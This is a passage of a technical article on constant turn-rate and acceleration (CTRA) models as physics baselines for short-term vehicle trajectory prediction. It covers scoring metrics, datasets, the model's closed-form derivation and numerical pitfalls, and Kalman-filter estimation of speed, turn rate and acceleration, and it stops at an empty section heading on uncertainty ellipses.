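# Constant turn-rate and acceleration models as baselines for short-term vehicle trajectory prediction

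## Short-term vehicle prediction and how it is scored

Vehicle trajectory prediction is the task of estimating where a road vehicle will be over the next few seconds from a short record of its motion. The constant turn-rate and acceleration model, or CTRA, is one of the simplest methods. It takes the vehicle's current speed, acceleration and turn rate (how fast its heading changes, also called the yaw rate) and computes where the vehicle would go if its acceleration and turn rate stayed constant. CTRA needs no training. Most recent research has focused on neural networks that learn from recorded traffic, and researchers compare these networks with CTRA and its even simpler relatives as physics baselines, which are predictors that use only motion equations.

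A car at 90 km/h covers 25 metres in a second, so a driver-assistance system that reacts only once another vehicle is in the car's way reacts too late. The system has to predict both that vehicle's path and the car's own. In a bend, the vehicle straight ahead may be in the neighbouring lane, and the system can tell whether it is relevant only by estimating the car's own path. Adaptive cruise control, which holds a gap to the vehicle in front, also uses that vehicle's acceleration as an input, according to *Observable dynamics and coordinate systems for automotive target tracking* (2010). In an automated vehicle, the predictor sits between perception, which finds and tracks other road users, and planning, which chooses the vehicle's own course. According to *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025), the planner receives the predicted paths and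 rules out any course that might end in a collision.

### What goes in and what comes out

The basic input is a track, a list of positions at regular intervals, often with heading and speed attached. Many learned predictors also take in the tracks of neighbouring vehicles and a detailed map with lane lines, crossings and stop signs, and some work directly from camera or laser-scanner data. A physics model needs only a starting position, heading and speed, plus turn rate and acceleration in some models. Abdel Madjid and colleagues say that a robust prediction needs at least seven to ten frames of history. When a vehicle has just come into view, many learned models fill in the missing frames with zeros. A physics model can start sooner, though it still needs a few frames to estimate a turn rate.

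A predictor outputs one or more future paths for a vehicle. Abdel Madjid and colleagues give the example of a lane whose arrows allow both going straight and turning left. Until the driver signals or starts to turn, both futures are plausible, and a predictor that outputs only one path must choose one of them or predict something in between. Current benchmarks therefore usually require six paths per vehicle, each with a confidence score, according to *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (Knoche, de Geus and Leibe, 2026).

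The prediction horizon is how far ahead a model predicts, in seconds. Dai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Foundation Models for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving*, write that current vehicle predictors usually predict three to six seconds ahead and that physics methods are useful for horizons of one second or less. "Short-term" here means up to about one second.

### Four physics models

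Physics-based methods are the oldest in the field. Some are kinematic, meaning they describe motion without modeling the forces that cause it. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) singles these out as simple and good enough when the surroundings have little influence and the prediction horizon is short. Four kinematic methods are relevant here, and they differ in which quantities they hold constant.

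The constant velocity (CV) model keeps speed and direction constant. Constant acceleration (CA) also keeps direction constant but lets speed change at its current rate. Constant turn rate and velocity (CTRV) keeps speed and turn rate constant, so the predicted path is a circular arc. Constant turn rate and acceleration (CTRA) keeps turn rate constant and lets speed change at its current rate; some authors call it CYRA, for constant yaw rate and acceleration. The two turning models assume that the vehicle cannot slide sideways, which is a fair approximation in normal driving but a poor one in a skid. For freeways, *How would surround vehicles move?* (2018) credits CV with capturing most of the motion, and suggests CA for dense traffic and CTRV for lane changes.

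Suppose a car has just entered a left-hand bend at 12 metres per second (43 km/h). Its heading swings left by 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees, every second, and the driver is braking gently, losing 2 metres per second of speed each second. The four models, starting from this same state, put the car in four different places:

| Model | After 1 s: ahead, left | After 3 s: ahead, left |
|---|---|---|
| CV | 12.0 m, 0 m | 36.0 m, 0 m |
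| CA | 11.0 m, 0 m | 27.0 m, 0 m |
| CTRV | 11.9 m, 1.2 m | 33.9 m, 10.5 m |
| CTRA | 10.9 m, 1.1 m | 25.7 m, 7.0 m |

When a car slows down in a bend, CV and CA predict that it will go straight and cross the outer edge of the road. CTRV follows the bend but places the car too far ahead because it assumes constant speed. The CV and CTRA predictions are 1.5 metres apart after one second, which is less than the width of a car, and more than 12 metres apart after three seconds.

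CTRA is the best of the four while the driver holds the wheel and the brake steady. When the driver straightens up at the end of a bend, the model still predicts a turn. *An Approach to Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Using Automatically Generated Traffic Maps* (2018) documents this at intersections, where a CYRA model predicted worse than a method that used the usual routes through the junction. Most manoeuvres there end within a few metres, and the turn rate and acceleration change with them.

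### Learned predictors

A learned predictor is usually a neural network, a function with millions of adjustable numbers that turns tracks, and often a map, into future paths. It learns from recorded traffic instead of being given rules of motion. Training examples are easy to obtain because, as Wilson, Qi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Argoverse 2*, a recording can be cut at any moment, with the part before the cut serving as the input and the part after it as the correct answer. A training program runs the network on an example, measures how far the predicted path lies from the recorded one, adjusts all the numbers slightly to shrink the gap, and repeats this over hundreds of thousands of scenes. Networks that output several paths are commonly trained with a winner-takes-all rule, which corrects only the path nearest to the recorded one and leaves the others free to cover other manoeuvres.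 Knoche and colleagues object that this rule copies the benchmark's score and produces tight clusters of paths instead of a realistic spread.

Early networks of this kind processed the track one time step after another (recurrent networks) or treated the scene as a picture seen from above (convolutional networks). Later ones represent vehicles and lanes as separate items and use attention, which calculates how relevant each item is to every other. A network built mainly from attention layers is called a transformer. Large language models use this design, and by 2025 and 2026 it was the common choice for motion prediction too. *MoCAR* (Xu, Cheng and Sester, 2026) compresses each 1.5-second piece of motion into 24 numbers and predicts the next piece from the earlier ones, much as a language model predicts the next word. Four pieces make up a six-second forecast. The network has 6.3 million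 adjustable numbers and takes 67 milliseconds per scene on a powerful graphics card. *PanguMotion* (Ren, Li and Song, 2026) builds transformer blocks from a language model, Pangu-1B, into a motion predictor.

### Measuring the error

All the common scores start from the displacement error, the straight-line distance in metres between the predicted and the true position at a given moment. Write d₁ for the error at the first predicted time step, d₂ for the second, and so on up to the last step, T. The average displacement error (ADE) and the final displacement error (FDE) are then

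ADE = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_T) / T  and  FDE = d_T.

To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second drifts left and slows down over the next three seconds. Path A is the CV prediction, and path B comes from another predictor. Positions are in metres, ahead and to the left.

| Time | True position | Path A | Error of A | Path B | Error of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | (10, 1) | (10, 0) | 1 m | (10, 2) | 1 m |
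| 2 s | (20, 3) | (20, 0) | 3 m | (20, 4) | 1 m |
| 3 s | (27, 4) | (30, 0) | 5 m | (27, 5) | 1 m |

The last error of A is the distance between (27, 4) and (30, 0), or √(3² + 4²) = 5 metres. Path A has an ADE of (1 + 3 + 5) / 3 = 3 metres and an FDE of 5 metres. For path B, both are 1 metre. Errors usually grow with time, so the FDE is normally larger than the ADE, and neither score is very informative without its horizon. The CV path in this example has an FDE of 1 metre at one second and 5 metres at three. Some studies, particularly of freeway traffic, instead report the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared error across all vehicles at one horizon. Squaring gives large errors more weight. Three vehicles with errors of 1, 3 and 5 metres have a mean error of 3 metres and a root mean squared error of 3.4 metres.

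If a predictor offers several paths, benchmarks generally use a best-of-K error, which scores only the prediction closest to the true path. These scores are called minADE and minFDE. A predictor that had offered both A and B above would get a minFDE of 1 metre, however bad A was. On the Argoverse 2 test set, Xu and colleagues report a final error after six seconds of 4.08 metres for a single path and 1.17 metres for the best of six from the same network. A CV or CTRA model offers only one path, so its error should be compared with the single-path figure.

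The same selection can make physics models look more accurate than they would be in use. *CoverNet* (2019) introduced a "physics oracle", which runs four models matching CV, CA, CTRV and CTRA and keeps the prediction closest on average to the actual path. A car could not use it while driving, because the choice requires knowing the future. *Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving with a Lane Heading Auxiliary Loss* (2020) used the nuScenes recordings and a six-second horizon, and reported an ADE of 4.61 metres and an FDE of 11.21 metres for plain CV. The oracle reduced these to 3.69 and 9.06 metres, so the best of the four predictions was still about 9 metres off on average after six seconds.

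The miss rate is the share of cases in which no predicted path comes close enough to the true one, and benchmarks define "close enough" differently. Argoverse 2 requires a predicted end point within 2 metres of the true end point. Waymo's *Motion Prediction* page sets separate limits along and across the vehicle's direction and scales them with its initial speed. The limits are half their full size for vehicles slower than 1.4 metres per second, full size for those faster than 11 metres per second, and increase linearly in between. Miss rates from the two benchmarks are therefore not directly comparable.

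### The recordings

Four collections of recorded traffic supply most of the evidence in the sections that follow.

| Recording | Where | Past shown | Horizon | Positions per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGSIM | Freeways and city streets in California and Atlanta | Each study chooses | Each study chooses | 10 |
| nuScenes | Boston and Singapore | 2 s | 6 s | 2 |
| Argoverse 2 | Six US cities | 5 s | 6 s | 10 |
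| Waymo Open Motion | Six US cities | 1.1 s | 8 s | 10 |

NGSIM is the oldest of these datasets and comes from a US government project to study driver behaviour. ITS DataHub's *Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) Open Data* page lists four sites: the US 101 and I-80 freeways, Lankershim Boulevard in Los Angeles and Peachtree Street in Atlanta. According to the Federal Highway Administration's *US Highway 101 Dataset* (2007), eight cameras on a 36-storey building filmed 640 metres of US 101 for 45 minutes one morning in June 2005, as congestion built up. The project set no prediction task, so horizons and test procedures differ between studies. In response, *Kinematic Single Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Baselines and Applications with the NGSIM Dataset* (2019) published reproducible CV baselines for others to compare against.

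The other three datasets come from vehicles fitted with sensors. nuScenes has 1,000 urban scenes. It gives two positions per second, so the first second of a forecast has only two points. Argoverse 2 has 250,000 scenarios of 11 seconds each. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset has more than 100,000 scenes and 570 hours of driving.

Argoverse 2 and Waymo over-represent unusual driving. Wilson and colleagues searched their recordings for crowded scenes and unusual motion because they considered much of driving boring. In *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*, Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021) observe that vehicles mostly go straight at constant speed, so they favoured road users that do not. The test sets therefore contain fewer of the cases that a CV model predicts best. Sharp turns are still a minority. Xu and colleagues counted 3,007 cases with a heading change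 of 45 degrees or more in the Argoverse 2 validation set, about one in eight. Their network's best-of-six final error was 1.99 metres on these cases, compared with 1.07 metres on the rest.

The standard scores also don't isolate error in the first second. Waymo computes its metrics at three, five and eight seconds, and the main figures on Argoverse 2 are the final error at six seconds and the average error over all six. According to Dai and colleagues, deep learning is strong at horizons of five seconds or more, and physics models at one second or less. There should be a crossover horizon between the two, where the learned predictor's mean error falls below that of the physics baseline, but a leaderboard that starts at three seconds may never show it. Emergency braking, however, depends heavily on the first second or two. When does a formula with no training predict better than a trained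 network, and what does that mean for judging whether the network is safe to drive with?

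## The equations of the constant turn-rate and acceleration model

CTRA describes a vehicle with six numbers: its position x and y on a flat map, its heading θ, its speed v, its turn rate ω and its acceleration a. Distances are in metres and angles in radians, and left turns count as positive. Speed and acceleration both point along the heading, so a negative a means the vehicle is braking. Their values at the moment of prediction are the starting state, which a tracking filter usually estimates from noisy sensor readings. From then on, ω and a stay fixed and the other four change with time.

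The model treats the road as flat. Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, use CTRA to correct the labelled positions of vehicles in Argoverse 2 and two other datasets. They work only in a top-down view and note that hilly terrain would need a three-dimensional version. The simplification adds little error to predictions. On a 10 percent slope, a car that drives 15 metres moves 14.93 metres horizontally.

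CTRA also assumes no sideways slip, and *Observable dynamics and coordinate systems for automotive target tracking* gives this as a reason to prefer it to a model that treats motion in x and y separately. Tyres slip slightly in every bend, and more as the sideways acceleration rises. Gustafsson and Hendeby give the sideways acceleration as speed times turn rate, which is 3 m/s² for a car travelling at 15 m/s and turning at 0.2 radians per second. By a common rule of thumb, the no-slip assumption is acceptable up to about half the sideways acceleration the tyres can hold. That limit is roughly 4 to 5 m/s² on dry asphalt, but only about 1 m/s² on packed snow.

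None of the six numbers describes the road or the traffic, so a CTRA path can leave the lane or pass through a parked lorry.

### Deriving the position

Speed and heading are simple. After t seconds they are

v(t) = v₀ + at  and  θ(t) = θ₀ + ωt,

where the subscript 0 marks the starting value. In a very short time dτ the vehicle covers a distance v dτ along its heading. The part of that distance along x is v cos θ dτ, and the part along y is v sin θ dτ. Adding up all these small steps from now until time t gives the position:

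x(t) = x₀ + ∫₀ᵗ (v₀ + aτ) cos(θ₀ + ωτ) dτ

y(t) = y₀ + ∫₀ᵗ (v₀ + aτ) sin(θ₀ + ωτ) dτ

Each integrand is a straight-line function of time multiplied by a sine or cosine, so integration by parts solves it. For x, the first step is

∫₀ᵗ (v₀ + aτ) cos(θ₀ + ωτ) dτ = [v(t) sin θ(t) − v₀ sin θ₀] / ω − (a/ω) ∫₀ᵗ sin(θ₀ + ωτ) dτ.

The remaining integral equals −[cos θ(t) − cos θ₀] / ω. Substituting it, and doing the same for y, gives the closed form:

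x(t) = x₀ + [v(t) sin θ(t) − v₀ sin θ₀] / ω + a [cos θ(t) − cos θ₀] / ω²

y(t) = y₀ − [v(t) cos θ(t) − v₀ cos θ₀] / ω + a [sin θ(t) − sin θ₀] / ω²

Justo Miro and colleagues use the same equations to correct laser scanner recordings. A rotating scanner typically takes about 100 milliseconds per sweep, during which a vehicle at 30 m/s travels 3 metres, so the laser points on that vehicle are not all measured at the same instant. The researchers use CTRA to shift each point forwards or backwards to a common time. A computer can do this in one step, without simulating the moments in between, because the equations can be evaluated directly for any t, positive or negative.

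### Special cases and the division by zero

With a = 0, the last term in each equation disappears and the speed stays at v₀. What remains is CTRV:

x(t) = x₀ + (v₀/ω) [sin θ(t) − sin θ₀]

y(t) = y₀ − (v₀/ω) [cos θ(t) − cos θ₀]

This is a circle of radius v₀/ω. *Maritime Vessel Tracking* (2025) projects ship positions with the same two equations and notes that they reduce to CV as ω approaches zero. For a ship that changes speed, the paper uses a separate straight-line formula, so it does not use the full CTRA expression.

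The straight-line case needs care because the closed form divides by ω and ω². At ω = 0 it becomes zero divided by zero, although a car driving straight ahead obviously has a position. Replacing the sine and cosine under the integrals with their power series removes the problem. For a car that starts at the origin and points along x, the result is

x(t) = v₀t + ½at² − ω² (v₀t³/6 + at⁴/8) + …

y(t) = ω (v₀t²/2 + at³/3) − …

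where the terms left out contain higher powers of ω. Setting ω to zero leaves x = v₀t + ½at² and y = 0, which is CA. If a is zero as well, only v₀t remains, and that is CV. The three simpler models are therefore all CTRA with one or both of its rates set to zero.

A turn rate that is tiny but not exactly zero can be worse, because the program returns a wrong position instead of crashing. Take a car at 15 m/s that brakes at 2 m/s² and turns at 0.00000001 radians per second. It should travel 14 metres in the next second. In double-precision arithmetic, the cosine of such a small angle rounds to exactly 1, the last term of the x equation vanishes, and the closed form returns 13 metres. In single precision, the same thing happens at about 0.0002 radians per second, a value that any car on a straight road may show. Single precision is a realistic case, since Autoware.Auto's *autoware::motion::motion_model::CatrModel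 Class Reference*, which documents a CTRA implementation in open-source driving software, lists a state stored in that format.

The usual remedy is to switch to another formula when the turn rate is below some threshold. If a program treats every turn rate under 0.025 radians per second as zero, the predicted position of a car at 15 m/s can be 0.19 metres to the side of its CTRA position after one second and 1.7 metres after three. Keeping the first sideways term of the series avoids this error. With that term and a threshold of 0.01 radians per second, the difference at the same speed is less than a centimetre after three seconds.

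The straight-line limit is also a good test of any CTRA formula copied from elsewhere. One version online, ufil's *Constant Turn Rate and Acceleration Model*, has this acceleration term in its x equation:

(a/ω²) [sin(θ₀ + ωt) − sin θ₀ − ωt cos θ₀]

With the heading along x, the bracket shrinks like ω³, faster than ω², so the whole term goes to zero as the turn rate does. The missing ½at² appears in the y equation instead. On a straight road, the equations would therefore predict that a car braking from 15 m/s at 2 m/s² covers the full 15 metres in one second, as if it had not braked, and moves 1 metre to the right. The page carries a warning that the software does not implement the model and that the text is for documentation only. Anyone who copied the equations into a baseline would still get a physics model that loses to a neural network because of this error.

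### A braking car in a bend

Suppose a car starts at the origin with its heading along x. It travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h), brakes at 2 m/s² and turns left at 0.2 radians per second. After one second its speed is 13 m/s and its heading is 0.2 radians. The closed form gives

x = 13 sin(0.2) / 0.2 − 2 [cos(0.2) − 1] / 0.04 = 12.9 + 1.0 = 13.9 m

y = [15 − 13 cos(0.2)] / 0.2 − 2 sin(0.2) / 0.04 = 11.3 − 9.9 = 1.4 m

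After three seconds the speed is 9 m/s, the heading is 0.6 radians, and the same calculation puts the car at (34.1, 9.6). The table compares this result with those of the simpler models and of a model that holds the curvature of the path constant instead of the turn rate.

| Model | Position after 1 s | Distance from CTRA | Position after 3 s | Distance from CTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV | (15.0, 0) | 1.7 m | (45.0, 0) | 14.5 m |
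| CA | (14.0, 0) | 1.4 m | (36.0, 0) | 9.8 m |
| CTRV | (14.9, 1.5) | 1.0 m | (42.3, 13.1) | 8.9 m |
| Constant curvature and acceleration | (13.9, 1.3) | 0.06 m | (34.6, 8.5) | 1.3 m |
| CTRA | (13.9, 1.4) | – | (34.1, 9.6) | – |

These distances measure how far the predictions are from each other, not from a real path. CA differs from CTRA almost entirely sideways, while CTRV differs mostly along the road. For comparison, the faulty formula above gives (15.0, 0.5) and (44.1, 4.4), the latter 11.3 metres from the correct CTRA position after three seconds.

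The name "constant acceleration" can also refer to another model, so a study that reports outperforming it may have outperformed either one. In CA as defined here, the car keeps to a straight line. Tracking engineers often mean that the acceleration vector stays constant in x and y, including its sideways part. Andersson and Lundberg (2026) call this constant Cartesian acceleration (CCA), an abbreviation that other authors use for constant curvature and acceleration. In the example, the starting acceleration is 2 m/s² backwards and 3 m/s² to the left. Holding this vector fixed puts the car at (14.0, 1.5) after one second, only 0.2 metres from the CTRA position. After three seconds the car is at (36.0, 13.5), 4.3 metres from the CTRA position, and its speed is 12.7 m/s and rising, although the example assumes that the driver is braking.

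When a car brakes, CTRA can predict a negative speed, which makes the car reverse after it stops. In the example, the speed reaches zero after 7.5 seconds, with the car at (46.5, 25.1) and facing almost directly left. Waymo scores predictions up to eight seconds ahead, so a benchmark prediction can reach this point even with gentle braking. A car at 10 m/s that brakes harder, at 5 m/s², stops after only two seconds. To prevent the reversal, the program computes the stopping time −v₀/a when a is negative, and for any later time it returns the position and heading at the stop. Clamping the speed at zero isn't enough on its own, because a fixed turn rate would keep rotating the stationary car.

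### Fixed turn rate and fixed steering

The radius of a vehicle's path is its speed divided by its turn rate. CTRA holds the turn rate constant, so the predicted path of a braking car curves ever more tightly. In the example, the radius falls from 75 metres at the start to 65 metres after one second and 45 metres after three. At 1 m/s it would be 5 metres, about as tight as an ordinary car can turn, and below that speed the car could not follow the predicted path. The predicted path of an accelerating car spirals outwards.

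A driver who brakes while holding the steering wheel still does not produce this motion. The kinematic bicycle model shows why. It merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one, and it assumes that each wheel rolls in the direction it points. Let L be the wheelbase, the distance between the axles, and δ the angle of the front wheel relative to the body. The middle of the rear axle then moves along a path of curvature

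κ = tan(δ) / L,

and the turn rate is ω = vκ. With a fixed steering angle the curvature is constant, and the turn rate falls in proportion to the speed. Constant steering angle and constant curvature are therefore the same assumption in this model, as long as the rear axle is the reference point. For a wheelbase of 2.8 metres, the 75-metre bend needs a wheel angle of about 2.1 degrees. CTRA implies that the driver gradually increases it to 3.6 degrees over the three seconds of braking.

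Autoware.Auto describes its CTRA model as equivalent to holding the throttle and steering angle fixed, and its paths as clothoids, curves whose curvature changes at a steady rate along their length. Both descriptions are inexact when the speed changes. A fixed steering angle gives a circle, but the curvature of a CTRA path changes with speed. The curvature also doesn't change at a steady rate along the path. In the braking example, it increases about twice as fast per metre in the last two seconds as in the first two.

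The distinction hardly matters over short horizons. After one second, the constant turn-rate and constant-curvature assumptions predict positions only 6 centimetres apart. The gap grows roughly with the cube of time and reaches 1.3 metres after three seconds. By then, constant curvature is the better description if the driver holds the wheel and the brake steady, but CTRA is still far closer to it than CV, CA or CTRV.

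In *On Motion Models for Target Tracking in Automotive Applications*, Bühren and Yang chose the steering angle as a state variable so that a driver who keeps the wheel and the pedal still corresponds to constant values in the model. The model needs the wheelbase, which a radar cannot measure on another vehicle. Bühren and Yang therefore use one default value for all vehicles, which rescales the estimated steering angle but leaves the path unchanged. Because turning depends on speed in their model, measurement noise cannot make a nearly stationary car appear to turn, as it can when the turn rate is a free variable.

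They also avoid the closed form, which they call numerically unfavourable because it needs separate expressions for turning and straight driving. Instead, for each short step, they move the vehicle in a straight line at the speed and heading it would have halfway through the step. They report no noticeable errors from this in numerous test runs. The same method works for CTRA and avoids division by zero. A single one-second step puts the braking car 4 centimetres from the exact position, and a single three-second step puts it 1 metre away. Using thirty steps of 0.1 seconds reduces the three-second error to about a millimetre.

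The choice of reference point can matter more than the choice between these models. The middle of the rear axle moves in the direction the car points. The centre of the body is ahead of the axle, so in a turn it also moves slightly sideways, towards the inside of the bend. If the centre is 1.4 metres ahead of the axle, applying the CTRA equations to it with the body's heading misplaces it by about 0.28 metres after one second in the example. That is more than four times the difference between constant turn rate and constant curvature. Datasets usually label the centre of a box drawn around the vehicle. Justo Miro and colleagues apply CTRA to that centre too, but they predict only from one label to the next, and the error over a tenth of a second is about 3 centimetres. Using the direction of travel as θ, instead of the body's heading, removes most of the error.

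### The 2008 comparison of motion models

*Comparison and evaluation of advanced motion models for vehicle tracking* (Schubert, Richter and Wanielik, 2008) is the standard reference for choosing among these models. It surveys many of them, especially models with curved paths, and compares them on a tracking task in different scenarios and driving situations. Schubert et al. used an unscented Kalman filter, which combines uncertain predictions with uncertain measurements, to merge GPS positions with odometry (motion measured by the vehicle's own sensors). They recorded a reference for the true path with a differential GPS receiver that used real-time kinematic corrections, a technique normally accurate to a few centimetres.

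*Observable dynamics and coordinate systems for automotive target tracking* reports that CTRA performed best in an earlier comparison, and adopted the model partly for that reason. Eighteen years after that comparison, Justo Miro and colleagues still describe CTRA as the best-performing motion model for curved paths in two dimensions. Both papers repeat the ranking without reporting the size of CTRA's advantage, which matters because the second-best model needs one fewer variable.

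More elaborate models are not necessarily better. *Performance Evaluation of a Maneuver Classification Algorithm Using Different Motion Models* (2022), which compares CV, CA, CTRV and CTRA in a simulation with one car following another, makes this point in its introduction. Each added variable describes a real aspect of the motion but also has to be estimated. If the estimate of a is wrong by 1 m/s², CTRA's predicted position is off by half a metre after one second. CTRV, which ignores acceleration, does no worse as long as the true acceleration is below 1 m/s². The simpler model can easily be the better one for a car cruising at nearly constant speed.

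Tracking is also an easier test than prediction. Every new measurement corrects the filter, so the motion model only has to predict the vehicle's motion until the next one. GPS receivers commonly deliver at least one position per second, and over that interval constant curvature and CTRA differ by centimetres in ordinary braking. A good tracking result therefore supports CTRA at horizons of up to about a second, but it is weak evidence for three seconds, where no new measurement corrects the prediction.

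*Comparative evaluation of Kalman filters and motion models in vehicular state estimation* (2021) tested both tracking and path prediction in extensive experiments with real vehicles. Predictions were more reliable when the model matched the vehicle's motion more closely, and they also depended on the quality of the speed estimate. This favours CTRA for a car braking through a bend and CV for one cruising down a straight road. It also means a physics baseline with the right equations can still predict badly if its starting state is inaccurate.

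## How the starting speed, turn rate and acceleration are estimated

For a car at 15 m/s, a turn-rate error of 0.1 radians per second shifts CTRA's one-second prediction about 0.75 metres sideways. A speed error of 1 m/s shifts it one metre along the road. Both effects grow with the prediction horizon. The size of the starting errors depends mainly on whether the system is predicting its own car or another vehicle.

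### Own vehicle and observed vehicle

A car measures its own motion directly, using wheel sensors for speed, a gyroscope for turn rate and an accelerometer for acceleration. *Observable dynamics and coordinate systems for automotive target tracking* takes these readings from the stability control system. A wheel that slips under hard braking turns too slowly, so the measured speed is too low, and on a 10 percent slope gravity adds about 1 m/s² to the accelerometer reading. Gyroscope errors matter less, since an error of 0.005 radians per second shifts the predicted position of a car at 15 m/s by only 4 centimetres after one second.

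For another vehicle, none of these readings is available unless that vehicle transmits them. A radar, lidar (laser scanner) or camera measures the vehicle's position relative to the sensor, and software estimates its speed, turn rate and acceleration from a series of these positions. The sensor moves with the car, so errors in measuring the car's own motion also affect the estimates. An error of 0.01 radians per second in the car's measured turn rate makes a vehicle 50 metres ahead appear to drift sideways at 0.5 m/s. The tracker in *Observable dynamics* therefore adds the uncertainty in the car's own motion to that of the observed vehicle at every step.

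The same paper compared three trackers on 50 simulated drives of 20 seconds, with a measurement every 40 milliseconds. In this test, the choice of coordinates affected the error more than the choice of motion model. A tracker that described the other vehicle's speed and acceleration relative to the moving car had a mean position error of 1.52 metres. Describing them relative to the ground reduced the error to 1.02 metres. Replacing the constant-acceleration model with CTRA then reduced it only to 0.95 metres, even though the simulated vehicles followed CTRA with some added noise.

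Radar is a partial exception because it measures speed through the Doppler effect, the frequency shift of a wave reflected by a moving object. Andersson and Lundberg (2026), in *Evaluating Motion Model Hypotheses for Automotive Radar Tracking*, simulated a radar with 20 measurements per second, a position noise of 0.15 metres and a Doppler noise of 0.1 m/s. Estimating speed from two successive positions would give an error of 4.2 m/s, about 40 times the Doppler error. But Doppler measures only motion towards or away from the sensor, so a car crossing at a right angle produces almost no Doppler shift. When a car turns, its front and rear move at different speeds relative to the radar, so a tracker can work out the turn rate from several reflections off the same car.

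### Differencing positions

The simplest way to get speed from positions is to subtract one from the next. Suppose a sensor reports the positions p₁, p₂ and p₃ at intervals of T seconds, each with an independent random error of standard deviation σ. Then

speed = (p₃ − p₂) / T, with an error of √2 σ / T

acceleration = (p₃ − 2p₂ + p₁) / T², with an error of √6 σ / T².

The factor √6 arises because independent errors add as squares, and 1² + 2² + 1² = 6. With a position noise of 5 centimetres, the results are:

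| Interval | Speed error | Acceleration error | Turn-rate error at 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s (10 Hz) | 0.7 m/s | 12 m/s² | 0.8 rad/s |
| 0.5 s (2 Hz) | 0.14 m/s | 0.5 m/s² | 0.03 rad/s |
| 1 s (1 Hz) | 0.07 m/s | 0.12 m/s² | 0.008 rad/s |

At 10 Hz the acceleration error is larger than the hardest braking of an ordinary car. The turn-rate error, which is the sideways acceleration error divided by the speed, is four times the turn rate of the car in the braking example. At 1 Hz the acceleration error is 100 times smaller, but the estimates are out of date. A speed calculated from two positions one second apart is the average over that second, so for a car braking at 2 m/s² it is 1 m/s higher than the current speed. The acceleration estimate covers two seconds, so it is one second out of date.

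Fitting a parabola to eleven positions (one second at 10 Hz) instead of using only three reduces the acceleration error from 12 to 0.34 m/s², but the estimate lags by half a second.

These figures assume that the errors are independent from frame to frame. In real tracks, errors often persist from one frame to the next, so the noise from differencing can be lower than the values in the table. For example, if a tracker places a vehicle 5 centimetres too far left in every frame, the offset cancels when positions are subtracted. The noise can also be briefly higher, for instance when a new side of the vehicle comes into view and the estimated centre jumps.

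### One cycle of a Kalman filter

A Kalman filter combines each new measurement with a prediction from the earlier ones. It stores an estimate s of the state, which for CTRA consists of six numbers, and a covariance P. This is a six-by-six table. Its diagonal holds the squared uncertainty of each number, and the other entries describe how the errors in two numbers are related. Törő, Bécsi and colleagues (2019), in *Sensitivity and Performance Evaluation of Multiple-Model State Estimation Algorithms*, write out the cycle, which in slightly different notation is:

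1. Predict: s⁻ = f(s) and P⁻ = F P Fᵀ + Q
2. Compare: r = z − h(s⁻) and C = H P⁻ Hᵀ + R
3. Correct: s = s⁻ + K r and P = (I − K H) P⁻, where K = P⁻ Hᵀ C⁻¹

Here f stands for the CTRA equations, z for the measurement and h for the measurement expected if the prediction is right. F and H describe how f and h respond to small changes in the state. R is the measurement noise, and Q is the process noise, which allows for changes the motion model leaves out. The gain K determines how far the estimate moves towards the measurement.

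The braking car from the previous section is travelling at 15 m/s, with an acceleration of −2 m/s² and a turn rate of 0.2 radians per second. For the next measurement, 0.1 seconds later, the filter predicts a position 1.49 metres ahead and 1.5 centimetres to the left, and a speed of 14.8 m/s. Suppose the sensor, with its noise of 5 centimetres, finds the car only 1.39 metres ahead, and the filter's uncertainty before the prediction was 0.1 metres in position and 1 m/s in speed. If we ignore the other uncertainties, the gain for position is 0.89, so the filter moves its position estimate back by 9 centimetres. It also lowers its speed estimate by 0.44 m/s, to about 14.4 m/s, although the sensor doesn't measure speed, because a car that falls short of its predicted position has probably been slower than estimated. The off-diagonal entries of P contain this relationship. The speed uncertainty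 falls from 1 to 0.75 m/s. Acceleration and turn rate affect position only through speed and heading, so the filter needs more cycles to correct them.

The original Kalman filter works only for linear equations, in which each new value is a weighted sum of the old ones. CV and CA in x and y coordinates meet this condition, but CTRA doesn't, because it multiplies speed by the sine and cosine of the heading. The extended Kalman filter replaces the nonlinear equations with their tangent at the current estimate. *IMM-MOT* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a tracker for lidar data, uses the ordinary filter for CV and CA and the extended one for CTRV and CTRA. The unscented Kalman filter instead passes a small set of sample states, commonly 13 for a six-number state, through the exact equations and calculates the new mean and covariance from the results.

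The extended filter's tangent approximation is accurate enough when the heading is well known. For a car at a steady 15 m/s, the filter predicts an advance of 15 metres along the estimated heading in one second, regardless of the heading uncertainty. The true average is 14.98 metres with an uncertainty of 0.05 radians, but 13.2 metres with an uncertainty of 0.5 radians, which is possible when a vehicle has just come into view.

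### Process noise, delay and jitter

Drivers constantly change the acceleration and turn rate that CTRA holds fixed. The process noise Q specifies how much these two values may change between measurements. If Q is small, the filter treats most of the difference between a measurement and its prediction as sensor noise, so it reacts slowly. Increasing Q makes the filter treat more of that difference as a change by the driver, so it reacts faster but also follows more of the sensor noise.

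Stronger filtering removes more sensor noise but makes the estimate slower to follow real changes. Suppose a simplified filter receives ten turn-rate readings per second and each time moves its estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards the new reading. With a fraction of 10 percent, only 23 percent of the noise remains, but half a second after a car enters a bend, the estimate has covered only 41 percent of the change in turn rate. If the car is travelling at 15 m/s and turning at 0.2 radians per second, this lag alone puts the one-second prediction nearly 0.9 metres too far towards the outside of the bend. With a fraction of 50 percent, the estimate covers 97 percent of the change in the same time, but 58 percent of the noise remains.

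No single process noise setting suits all driving. Andersson and Lundberg used a search program to find the setting that gave their CTRA tracker the best score in each scenario. For changes in turn rate, the best value was about 0.15 in a roundabout, more than 9,000 times the best value of 0.000016 for cars driving straight. A baseline whose filter was tuned on straight roads may therefore perform badly in bends.

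### From covariance to an uncertainty ellipse

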